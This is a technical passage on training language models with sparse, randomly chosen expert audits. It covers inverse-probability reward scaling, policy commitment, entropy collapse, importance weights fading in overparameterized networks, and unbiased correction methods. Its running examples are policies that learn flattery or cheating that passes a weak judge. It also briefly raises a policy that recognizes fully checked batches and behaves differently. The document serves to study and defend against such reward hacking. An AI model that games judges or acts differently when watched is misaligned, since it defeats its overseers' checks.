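There is a 90% chance that this audit falls on the worse answer. The reward of 100 then lowers the better answer's log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other answer's) by 1. In the other 10% of cases, the audit falls on the better answer and raises its log-odds by 18. The average change is

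0.9 · (−1) + 0.1 · 18 = +0.9

so the average update correctly favors the better answer, but nine runs in ten have moved the wrong way. In those runs the better answer's share falls to 3.9%. The next audit is even more likely to fall on the worse answer, which would lower the share again. After 100 audits, or about 10,000 outputs, the expert has still not seen the better answer in about 62% of runs, and its share in those runs is about 0.1%.

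A policy that gives the better answer 0.1% of the time needs about 100,000 outputs to produce it 100 times. Even then, there is a 37% chance that the expert has checked none of those 100 answers.

With a step size of 0.0001, nearly every run would reach the better answer, but raising its share from 10% to 90% would take about 270,000 outputs.

A policy is less likely to get trapped when the expert's audits penalize its answers. In the flattery example, a policy that mostly flatters keeps producing flattering answers for the expert to penalize, and each penalty pushes it away from flattery. A policy is more likely to get trapped when the expert praises an acceptable answer before seeing a better one.

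### Baselines with equal noise and different outcomes

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the amount of noise in the gradient estimate does not determine whether a policy gets trapped. The variance of the estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one give equally noisy estimates. They compared such a pair on a choice between three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best option 0.6% of the time. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled on the option worth 0.7.

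With a low baseline, even poor choices have a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it samples. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline gives most choices a negative advantage, which makes the policy less likely to repeat them and keeps its choices varied for longer.

Their runs used the natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each sampled option's update by its probability. In a simpler test with two options worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, 5%, 14% or 22% of runs ended on the worthless option, with the share rising as the step size increased. They also proved that the minimum-variance baseline can lead this method to a worse option in a case where a noisier baseline guarantees the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly shows that using the policy's average reward as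 the baseline makes the natural gradient converge to the best policy by making the updates less aggressive rather than by reducing their variance, which remains unbounded.

With audits, the baseline's effect depends on whether the trainer subtracts it before or after dividing by p. Subtracting 1.5 after dividing leaves an audited worse answer with a reward of 98.5, which still commits the policy to that answer. Subtracting 1.5 from the expert's verdict before dividing gives (1 − 1.5)/0.01 = −50 for the worse answer and +50 for the better one. The average gradient is the same, but every audit favors the better answer. In the example, the first audit raises the better answer's log-odds by either 0.5 or 4.5, and the average is still 0.9.

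This works because 1.5 lies between the two rewards. The policy's average expert reward would also lie between them, so a developer could instead use an estimate of that average from earlier audits. But with many possible answers, some that aren't the best would still be above average, and praise for those could commit the policy to one of them.

### How fast an update rule commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure how quickly an algorithm commits to an action by supposing that it samples that action at every step. If the total probability of all other actions then shrinks like 1/t^α after t steps, the algorithm's committal rate for that action is α. They prove that an algorithm is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

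The threshold is 1 because the chance of sampling one action forever is the product of its probabilities at every step. If the total probability of the other actions shrinks like 1/t, its sum over all steps is infinite and the product is zero, so the policy must eventually try another action. If it shrinks like 1/t², the sum is finite and the policy may never try another action.

The ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1 for softmax policies, which give each action its own parameter and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. An action's update contains a factor of one minus its probability, so the steps shrink as the policy becomes certain. Using the natural gradient, or dividing the gradient by its length, prevents this shrinking. Both methods have an infinite committal rate and can settle permanently on any action. Adam also enlarges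 small gradients, so it may have the same problem, though the theorem does not cover it.

An algorithm that never updates has a committal rate of 0, so a low rate doesn't ensure learning. Mei and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an algorithm that converges faster than 1/t must sometimes fail. One remedy they analyze is to make several independent runs and keep the best. If each run has a 62% chance of getting stuck, the chance that ten runs all get stuck is 0.8%. However, a developer would have to train the model ten times and have enough expert checks to identify the best run.

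These proofs assume rewards above 0 and at most 1, observed without noise. Scaled audit rewards violate both conditions, since the same output may earn 0 or 100. Without a judge score or a baseline, unaudited outputs don't change the policy, so how quickly it commits depends on the number of audits rather than the number of outputs.

### Where the audit rate enters the guarantees

Later theorems allow noisy rewards. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that the ordinary policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 if the step size is

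η = Δ² / (40 · K^(3/2) · R³)

Here K is the number of actions, Δ is the smallest difference between any two actions' average rewards, and R is the largest absolute value a reward can have. A bandit is a one-step choice, like a single prompt with a fixed list of answers. The theorem assumes an exact softmax policy, bounded rewards, and no two actions with the same average reward.

Audits multiply R by 1/p and leave Δ unchanged. At an audit rate of 1%, the permitted step size is therefore a million times smaller than under full checking. In the two-answer example, it falls from about 0.001 to about 10⁻⁹. The theorem's bound on how far the policy is from the best action also grows by a factor of a million, and it grows further if the best action's probability ever becomes very small.

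The factor of a million is probably far too pessimistic, since a step size of 0.0001 works in the example. The formula treats every reward as if it could be at its maximum, but the average square of a scaled audit reward grows only in proportion to 1/p. A proof that used this average might need a step size only about 100 times smaller than under full checking.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives a less demanding condition for rewards between 0 and 1. The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Over n steps, the permitted step size is

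η ≤ Δ_min² / (120 · Δ_max · log(nK))

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest amounts by which a worse action falls short of the best. Applying this to audits means rescaling the rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the permitted step size 1/p² times smaller, or 10,000 times at p = 0.01. Some reduction seems unavoidable. In a continuous-time version of the problem, Lattimore found cases where too large a step makes the regret grow in proportion to the length of the run. The paper also reports that other researchers found a small error in the 2023 proof of the convergence speed, which probably weakens the regret bound slightly.

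According to *Small steps no more* (2025), however, the ordinary policy gradient eventually reaches the best action at any constant step size, under the same assumptions as the 2023 paper. The two results are compatible because getting there can take a very long time. In simulations with four actions, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best action after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were.

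The theorem also applies to the two-answer example, so every run there eventually escapes. Of the runs that missed the better answer in their first 100 audits, half would find it within about 100,000 audits and 90% within about a trillion.

Chung and colleagues recommend sampling outputs from a second policy that keeps every action reasonably probable, and correcting for the difference between the two policies with probability ratios. They prove that the trained policy then converges to the best action if the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than 1/√t. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) finds that sampling from a different policy can also speed up convergence under certain conditions. A language model has far too many possible responses to give each a useful minimum probability, but a trainer could mix in responses from an earlier version of the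 model.

Language models also violate the assumption that each answer has its own parameter. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result for any constant step size to policies that are linear in a set of features, if the features meet certain conditions. Such policies are still much simpler than neural networks. When parameters are shared, an audit on one prompt can also cause the policy to commit to an answer on another prompt, or help it recover from a wrong one.

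### Entropy collapse in language models

Researchers usually track commitment in language models through entropy,

H = −Σ π · log π

which is zero when the model always makes the same choice and highest when all choices are equally likely. Cui and colleagues (2025) observed that entropy collapses early in training, which limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon, as *R^3* (2026) summarizes their work. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) gives their fitted relation between entropy H and performance R:

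R = −a · exp(H) + b

Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching b − a at zero entropy. On this account, a model improves by making its outputs less varied, and stops improving when they no longer vary.

According to *ENVS* (2026), entropy falls when the choices the policy already favors also tend to have higher advantages. *ENVS* reports this pattern throughout training with four methods, including PPO and GRPO. Entropy losses compound because each new batch comes from a narrower policy. Online policy gradients can sometimes raise entropy without an explicit bonus for it, although *ENVS* claims they cannot. For example, if a policy chooses a flattering answer over a single alternative 95% of the time, penalizing flattery raises its entropy until the two answers are equally likely.

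The fitted relation may not be causal, because a model that learns the right answer also stops giving wrong ones, which lowers its entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without entropy falling, and that entropy was an unreliable predictor of performance on most benchmarks. It traced entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the finding by Chung and colleagues that low baselines make a policy commit. It also found that more severe collapse was associated with less reliable confidence.

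Low entropy can even be a useful training target. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), models trained only to reduce their entropy, with no outside supervision, scored higher on mathematics and science benchmarks. The largest gains came from models that had started near zero because they did not follow instructions, but models that already followed them improved too. *What Broke & Why* describes some low-entropy runs as "productive sharpening" and reports that accuracy zigzagged in a run that kept its entropy. It recommends reading entropy together with validation results.

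PPO's clip can also change entropy even when rewards carry no useful signal. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under random rewards and certain conditions, the clip's upper limit lowers entropy and its lower limit raises it. Falling entropy is therefore weak evidence that unbiased updates have caused the policy to commit.

Researchers have tried several remedies besides wider clipping limits. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random, delays the collapse but does not prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). *UloRL* (2025) excludes from training the tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with high probability, and entropy then rose in all three models tested. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the few tokens whose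 probabilities and advantages contribute most to the pattern they identified. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists a setting that selects 0.02% of tokens.

KL-Cov would work badly with audits. If an audited response has an advantage about a hundred times larger than the others, its tokens will dominate those KL-Cov selects, so the KL penalty will mostly restrain what the model has just learned from the expert. *UloRL*'s rule would cause a milder problem by dropping some of the expert's positive feedback while keeping all of the negative feedback.

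### Telling commitment from noise and bias

A run may fail to learn from audits because of noise, bias or a policy that commits too early. These causes look alike on a single reward curve, but they need different fixes.

| | Noise | Bias | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average update at a fixed policy | correct | wrong | correct |
| Runs with different random seeds | approach the same good answer at different speeds | tend towards the same wrong answer | settle on different answers |
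| More training with the same settings | helps | does not help, and may do harm | hardly helps once the policy has committed |
| Likely remedy | more audits per update | removing the step that distorts the average | smaller steps from the start, or sampling neglected answers |

A developer can test for bias by saving a copy of the model early in training and having the expert check a few hundred of its outputs. The developer can then repeat the random audit selection thousands of times using the same verdicts, and run each selection through the training code. If the average update differs from the update computed with every output checked, the code is biased at that point in training. The test has to use an early copy because a policy that has already committed may no longer produce the outputs that would reveal the problem.

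Comparing random seeds is harder with many prompts because each run will be lucky on some and unlucky on others, so commitment can lower the overall score by a similar amount every time. The gap that Li and colleagues found on arithmetic puzzles in all three seeds could therefore come from either commitment or bias. If commitment were the cause, different seeds should fail on different puzzles.

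## Reusing weighted audits in networks that can fit every example

The sixth premise of the expectation argument is that optimizing the right expected objective yields the right model. In on-policy training, every batch brings new outputs and a new random choice of which ones the expert audits. A developer can also store the expert's verdicts and train on them many times, for instance to build a reward model, a network that predicts the expert's reward. The random choice is then made only once, so although the weighted loss has the right average over all the sets of audits that could have been selected, the model trains on only one of those sets.

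### One perfect fit for every weighting

With N outputs, the weighted loss on a stored set is

L(f) = (1/N) · Σ (Aᵢ / pᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), rᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for output i, rᵢ is the expert's reward, pᵢ is the audit rate for that output and ℓ measures the error. For any model chosen before the coin flips, L averages to the loss under full checking. If every output has the same audit rate, all stored audits have the same weight, which only rescales the loss. The weights matter when the rates differ.

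Suppose an expert audits 10% of 1,000 suspicious answers, scoring each −1, and 1% of 1,000 routine answers, scoring each +1. The stored set holds 100 suspicious answers, each with a weight of 10, and 10 routine ones, each with a weight of 100. A model that must give every answer the same score would learn 0 with the weights, as it would if the expert had checked every answer, and −0.82 without them. A network that can tell the two kinds apart reaches zero loss with or without the weights by scoring suspicious answers −1 and routine ones +1.

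Large networks are usually overparameterized: they have more parameters than training examples and can fit every example. If no term of the loss can fall below zero, a model that brings every term to zero minimizes the weighted sum for any positive weights. The weights can still change the path training takes without necessarily changing the model it ends with.

A network can also memorize which answers were randomly audited. Suppose a reward model trains on total rewards for 100 flattering answers, one of which the expert audited. If the model couldn't tell the answers apart, it would predict their average, −0.9. But a network that can fit every example reaches zero loss by predicting −99.9 for the audited answer and +0.1 for each of the other 99. A new flattering answer will probably resemble one of those 99 and so get a prediction near +0.1.

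### Cats, dogs and weights of up to 256

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, this share had no clear relationship to the weights. Models with 17 different weightings also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

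Byrd and Lipton then varied the training.

| Change to the training | Did the weights still affect the classifier? |
|---|---|
| stopping early | yes |
| L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters) | partly |
| batch normalization, in a deeper network | partly |
| dropout (switching off random units during training) | no |
| Adam instead of SGD | no |
| wrong labels on 5% of the images | hardly |

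The effect can fade slowly. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognize sentences with the same meaning, models with extreme weights needed more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

L2 regularization is an awkward remedy because it makes a weight's effect depend on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the audit rate. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that L2 regularization restored some of the weights' effect only when the training data were balanced, but audits collected at unequal rates will often be unbalanced.

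### Why the weights fade

A linear classifier shows the mechanism. It labels an input x with the sign of θ · x. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the margin y(θ · x) is positive whenever the classifier is right. The usual loss, ln(1 + exp(−margin)), is close to exp(−margin) when the margin is large. Reward models that learn from pairs of answers commonly use the same loss, with the difference between the two answers' scores as the margin.

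Once θ classifies every example correctly, making it longer raises all the margins and lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite minimum and gradient descent keeps lengthening θ. Let c be the length of θ and mᵢ the margin that example i would have if θ had length 1. A weighted term is then approximately

wᵢ · exp(−c · mᵢ) = exp( −c · (mᵢ − ln(wᵢ)/c) )

A weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin mᵢ by 4.6/c, which approaches zero as c grows. The examples with the smallest margins therefore come to dominate the loss, whatever their weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of θ converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the closest examples. An algorithm's tendency to choose one solution among many that fit the data is called its implicit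 bias. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simpler argument for whole-number weights in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 100 is the same as including 100 copies of it, and copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the limit is also the same for any starting point and any small enough step size. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the result to a class of deep networks, and that the margins of networks trained on standard image sets kept growing, consistent with the result.

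Squared error, which suits a reward model that predicts numerical verdicts, leads to a similar result for a different reason. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) point out that every update to a linear model is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum, added to the starting parameters, fits all the examples, so any weighting that brings the error to zero ends at the same model. They prove that very wide neural networks behave almost the same way, provided the example weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. They also show that regularization changes the result only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

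### When the weights do matter

These theorems describe training that continues forever. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that a linear classifier's distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps. Halving their bound can mean training for a million steps instead of a thousand. In the meantime, the weights affect how fast the classifier approaches the limit and how well it performs on new data.

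The weights also keep their influence when no model can fit all the examples. If an expert gives different verdicts on identical answers, the weights determine where the model's prediction falls between them. The wrong labels in the cat and dog experiment didn't have this effect because each belonged to a different photograph, which the network could memorize.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early training of a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, so with ten times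 as many examples, the model learns the common digits about √10, or 3.2, times as fast. Suitable weights nearly remove this gap, but training ends at the same fit with or without them.

Wang and colleagues instead replace the exponential tail of the usual loss, which they blame for the problem, with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/margin. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier must separate a bad answer at −1 from a good one at +1, and the bad answer has weight w. If the score is a(x − b), where a is the steepness and b the boundary, then for a given a, the exponential loss is lowest at b = ln(w)/(2a). For 1/margin, the loss is lowest at b = (√w − 1)/(√w + 1), which doesn't depend on a.

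| Weight of the bad answer | Boundary, exponential loss, a = 5 | Boundary, exponential loss, a = 50 | Boundary, 1/margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

In image experiments with networks that fit all their training data, the slower-falling loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than the usual loss with the same kind of weighting. Stopping training early helped with both losses.

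Their theory doesn't favor the unbiased weights, however. If one class has τ times as many training examples as the other but the two are equally common when the classifier is used, the unbiased weights give each example of the rarer class τ times the weight of an example of the other. For the 1/margin loss in very high dimensions, Wang and colleagues prove a low error rate when that ratio is about τ³. With 100 suspicious answers and 10 routine ones, each routine answer would get about 1,000 times the weight of a suspicious one instead of 10 times. The weights that make the loss correct on average therefore aren't necessarily the ones that produce the best classifier.

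### Drawing an example more often

Instead of giving an audit ten times the weight, a trainer can draw it from the stored set ten times as often. This is called resampling, and on average it gives the same gradient as reweighting. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows with a small example why the results can still differ.

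Their model has one parameter, θ, and two groups of examples. The first group makes up 40% of the population and pulls θ towards −1, but only when θ is at or below 0. The second makes up 60% and pulls θ towards +1, but only when θ is above 0. The loss therefore has two minima, and the one at +1 is lower. In the stored data, 90% of examples come from the first group and 10% from the second. To correct for the mismatch with the population, reweighting multiplies the second group's gradients by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while resampling draws that group 60% of the time.

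Suppose θ is near +1 and the learning rate is 0.5. Under reweighting, an example from the second group multiplies θ − 1 by 1 − 0.5 · 6 = −2, so θ overshoots +1 and lands twice as far away on the other side. Under resampling, the factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Examples from the first group have no effect here.

| For θ near +1 | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing the second group | 10% | 60% |
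| Factor applied to θ − 1 by such a draw | −2 | 0.5 |
| Average factor per step | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average squared factor per step | 1.30 | 0.55 |

On average, both methods bring θ 30% closer to +1 at each step. But under reweighting the average squared distance grows by 30% per step, so θ doesn't stay near +1. Starting from 1.1, successive draws from the second group take it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. There, only the first group has any effect, and θ settles at −1, the worse minimum. Every reweighted run that starts close to +1, but not exactly on it, eventually settles at −1. Resampled runs that start close to +1 converge to it.

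A lower learning rate would prevent this failure. Under An and colleagues' stability condition, reweighting is stable near +1 at learning rates up to 1/3, and resampling at rates up to 2. They use a second example to argue that reweighting can favor the worse minimum in the long run even at small learning rates, because the noise is greatest around the minimum that depends on the undersampled group.

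They also compared the methods on real data, using Adam. In predicting which bank customers would open a deposit account, resampling scored 0.952 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.931 for reweighting and 0.928 for no correction. Resampling also had the lowest error in predicting house prices. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) likewise proves that resampling and reweighting are equivalent when each update uses all the data, and that reweighting gives noisier updates when each update uses only part of it.

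Resampling reduces the noise but doesn't add any verdicts. In the audit example, each of the 10 routine answers would make up 5% of all draws, so the network would see them often and could memorize them early. Repeating examples doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary, so resampling also doesn't prevent the fading that Byrd and Lipton observed. They found that removing examples from a class did change the final classifier, but balancing the audits this way would require discarding 90 of the 100 verdicts on suspicious answers. If all outputs are audited at the same rate, there is nothing to rebalance, and resampling is the same as training on the audited outputs alone.

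### Reward models and fresh outputs

How much this matters for a reward model depends on how long it trains on the same data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) says that training for one epoch is common, although several recent projects got strong results with two or more. The report on the language model *Command A* (2025) says that its reward models memorized so heavily that performance collapsed in a second epoch. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), however, found that held-out accuracy didn't fall significantly even after five. For simulated robots that learn from stored preferences, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained reward models for 300 epochs and often got better results with 5,000.

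Training for most reward models for language models therefore probably stops while the weights still have some effect. The number of epochs is an imperfect guide to whether they do, since a large network may fit a few hundred audits very quickly. Training only the last layer leaves fewer parameters to adjust, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting in that setting when examples outnumber parameters. But audits may be too scarce for last-layer training to help. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that a linear classifier can almost always separate the training data when inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples, so a last layer with several thousand inputs could probably separate a few hundred audits perfectly.

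A developer can test this by training the reward model twice, with and without the weights, and comparing the two models on audits kept out of training. The weighted error on those audits is still an unbiased estimate, because their coin flips did not influence either model.

The same problem arises when a developer fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a stored set of audited answers. It matters much less for on-policy training that uses each output once, because the policy can't fit both the judge's and the expert's scores by memorizing which old answers the expert checked. The policy can still settle on a poor answer, but because of which new outputs it produces, not because the audit weights have lost their effect. PPO also reuses a batch for only a few updates, or even 16, which is far short of the hundreds of epochs in the image experiments.

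### Kinds of output that the expert never saw

Fitting every stored audit perfectly does not determine how the model treats outputs unlike the audited ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an unusual fault and the expert audits 1% of 100,000 answers. About ten answers have the fault, and there is a 90% chance that the expert audits none of them. The weighted loss is still correct on average because a faulty answer gets a weight of 100 in the few cases where the expert audits it. Usually, however, the stored audits contain no example of the fault, and reweighting them cannot add information about it.

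Byrd and Lipton also gave the cat and dog classifiers photographs from eight other classes, such as cars and trucks, which fit neither label. On average, 71% of models with different seeds agreed on the label, compared with 78% for cats and dogs. The models nearly always labeled images of random noise as cats, although nothing in the training data supported that answer. Agreement between several trained models is therefore poor evidence that the audits determined their behavior.

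The argument by Zhai and colleagues gives the exact limit for linear models. Training only adds multiples of the audited inputs to the parameters, so an input perpendicular to every audited input keeps its initial score. If a developer starts the reward model as a copy of the judge, flattery that shares no features with the audited answers keeps the judge's +0.1, no matter how many epochs the model trains. Real networks share features between inputs, so an audit of one answer usually affects others, but not necessarily in the way the expert would want.

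In a small navigation task, *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022) found that a reward model trained on 100 human preferences overfitted them and gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a reward model depends on the distribution of its training data even with unlimited data, and that with limited data its accuracy depends on how many examples lie nearby.

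## Training procedures that keep the audit signal unbiased

If the expert gives the only reward and every output has the same chance p of an audit, the trainer can use only the audited outputs, without dividing their rewards by p. The average direction of training stays the same, and no reward is a hundred times larger than the others.

### Training on audited outputs alone

With weight 1, each output contributes A · r · ∇ log π, where A is 1 if the expert audits it and 0 otherwise. The coin flip does not depend on the output, so

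E[ A · r · ∇ log π ] = p · E[ r · ∇ log π ] = p · ∇J

The factor p reduces the gradient's size but doesn't change its direction. If the trainer averages over the M audited outputs in a batch instead of all N, the factor disappears, and the average equals ∇J in expectation whenever M ≥ 1.

A random sample of a policy's outputs has the same distribution as a smaller batch from that policy, so training only on audited outputs is the same as a fully checked run with smaller batches. This holds even if later steps are nonlinear. The table gives the average gradient for the flattery parameter when half the answers are flattering. In the third column, the judge's +0.1 counts only on audited answers.

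| Step in the training code | Scaled audit rewards | Audited outputs alone | Every output checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| reward clip at ±5 | +0.012 | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| whitening in batches of 64 | +0.34 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| GRPO in groups of eight | +0.44 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

For the last two rows, the batch must contain 64 audited outputs, and the expert must check all eight responses in a group.

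Using only audited outputs makes training slower or updates noisier. At an audit rate of 1%, a policy has to produce about 6,400 outputs to fill a batch with 64 audited ones. The trainer never uses the other 6,336, so it could instead sample 64 outputs and send them all to the expert. Random selection is still useful when the outputs exist anyway, as in a deployed system, or when a policy might recognize a fully checked batch and behave differently in it.

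This method also needs fewer verdicts for the same precision. In the flattery example, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average gradient takes about 245 audits with scaled rewards and 100 with audited outputs alone. Much of the saving comes from dividing by the actual number of audits, so that a batch with unusually many audits no longer produces an unusually large update.

Ignoring unlabeled outputs may lose less accuracy than expected. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, only some of which had known answers. Adding 3,000 unlabeled problems to 1,000 labeled ones, with a reward based on the model's own uncertainty, raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Their own method, which used an unlabeled problem only if the model's progress on it resembled its progress on labeled ones, raised accuracy by 3.2 points.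 However, a known answer can be used to score any number of responses to its problem, while an expert's verdict covers only one response.

If audit rates differ between outputs, giving every audited output a weight of 1 overweights the kinds of output the expert checks most often. The trainer can correct this without large weights by multiplying each advantage by p_min/pᵢ, where p_min is the lowest audit rate and pᵢ is that output's rate. With rates of 10% for suspicious answers and 1% for routine ones, the weights are 0.1 and 1. The weight has to multiply the whole advantage, which is the reward minus the baseline. If it multiplies only the reward, the baseline no longer averages out, because the audited outputs are not a uniform sample of the policy's outputs.

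Inverse-probability weights alone do not prevent later training steps from introducing bias. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents when to ask a user for clarification, deliberately samples some choices more often than the policy would and uses these weights to correct for the difference. Its proof covers only the unclipped gradient, not PPO's ratio clip or the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

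### Keeping the judge on every output

Many developers will want to keep a judge score on every output, because it provides a signal between audits. Giving the expert's score a weight of 1 then fails, because flattery would earn 0.1 from the judge every time and −1 from the expert only 1% of the time, for an average reward of +0.09.

The trainer can restore the balance by multiplying the judge's scores by p instead of dividing the expert's verdicts by p. The average reward for flattery is then 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009, which is p times the correct −0.9. No reward exceeds 1 in size, so fixed reward clips do no harm. But the penalty is still about a thousand times the size of the usual reward, so whitening and Adam distort the average exactly as before.

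Moya and colleagues handle the judge's signal and the audit signal separately. Their projected audit correction starts with the gradient that would make audited faults less probable, removes the part that points along or against the judge's gradient, and adds the rest to the update. To first order, the judge's acceptance rate then rises as fast as it would have without audits, while correct answers replace faulty ones. The random choice of which answers to audit does not affect the judge's gradient, so it does not affect the projection either. The correction is therefore linear in the audits, and random audits give the right average before the optimizer acts.

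They tested this on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% correct answers. With the correction, the model reached 97.2% when the expert labeled every accepted answer and 95.2% when the expert labeled a random quarter. These runs used Adam, so the method can work despite at least one nonlinear step, but they don't show whether it works when the expert labels only 1% of accepted answers. The proof also assumes that the audits cover every fault the policy produces, and Moya and colleagues warn that finite samples, optimizers and large steps can each undo the intended effect.

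### Auditing whole groups

GRPO's division by the standard deviation biases the signal from scattered audits because a single audited penalty accounts for most of the spread in its group's rewards. Li and colleagues calculate the total advantage of the cheating responses, divided by group size, for a group of four cheating and four failed responses. It is +0.468 without audits and −0.468 when the stronger check covers every response that passes the weak test. With random single audits at a rate of 28%, each scaled to be unbiased before normalization, it is +0.016, so the audits nearly cancel the reward for cheating but don't reverse it.

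The repair is to flip one coin for the whole group and scale only after normalizing. Let B be 1 if the expert audits the group and 0 otherwise. The trainer normalizes the group twice, once with the judge's scores and once with the corrected rewards, and uses

Aᵢ = Aᵢ(judge) + (B/p) · [ Aᵢ(corrected) − Aᵢ(judge) ]

B averages p, so Aᵢ averages Aᵢ(corrected), as it would under full checking. This makes the divisor independent of the coin flip, which it is not when audits are scattered. Li and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased and credit it to Sakib and colleagues.

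Suppose a group has four flattering and four plain answers. Each flattering answer has an advantage of +1 under the judge's scores and −1 under the corrected rewards. Without an audit, it gets +1. With an audit, it gets 1 + 100 · (−2) = −199. The average is 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−199) = −1, which is the correct advantage. Across all group compositions, the average gradient for flattery is −0.46, the same as under full checking.

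The drawback is that the −199 still passes through gradient clipping and Adam. The expert also checks eight answers to one prompt at a time, which covers fewer prompts than eight scattered audits would. If the expert gives the only reward, the trainer can avoid the large numbers by training only on audited groups, with weight 1.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show that an unbiased audit signal isn't enough to train a model well. On arithmetic puzzles, scaling single audits lowered held-out accuracy by 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points compared with the best rule they tested, and the group correction lowered it by a similar amount. In one run, choosing groups by how many of their responses had passed the weak test recovered most of the accuracy lost with the group correction. Without this change, the group correction still performed nearly as well as the best rule on programming problems.

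That best rule gives a biased signal and never divides by p. It audits whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest responses pass the weak test, because a cheating response has a larger advantage when few others pass. Each caught cheat gets a fixed penalty, as far below the reward for failing as the reward for passing is above it. On programming problems, this rule nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three seeds. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing groups in random order left 36% to 52% of responses cheating late in training, and auditing single responses at random left 46% to 56%. A developer who drops the division by p therefore needs a good way to choose audits.

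### Leave-one-out baselines

Another repair is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) takes k responses to one prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ Rⱼ, summed over j ≠ i

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient is exactly unbiased. The advantage is linear in the rewards, so scaled audits still give the correct advantage on average. In the flattery example, the average advantage is −0.225, compared with −0.20 for Dr. GRPO, whose baseline includes the response's own reward.

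RLOO keeps the noise of the scaled rewards and spreads it through the group. If the expert audits one of four flattering answers in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about −99.9. The other three flattering answers get about +14.3 each, and the plain answers about +14.2, because the penalty lowers the average they are compared with. The positive advantages of the unaudited flattering answers cancel out only over many groups.

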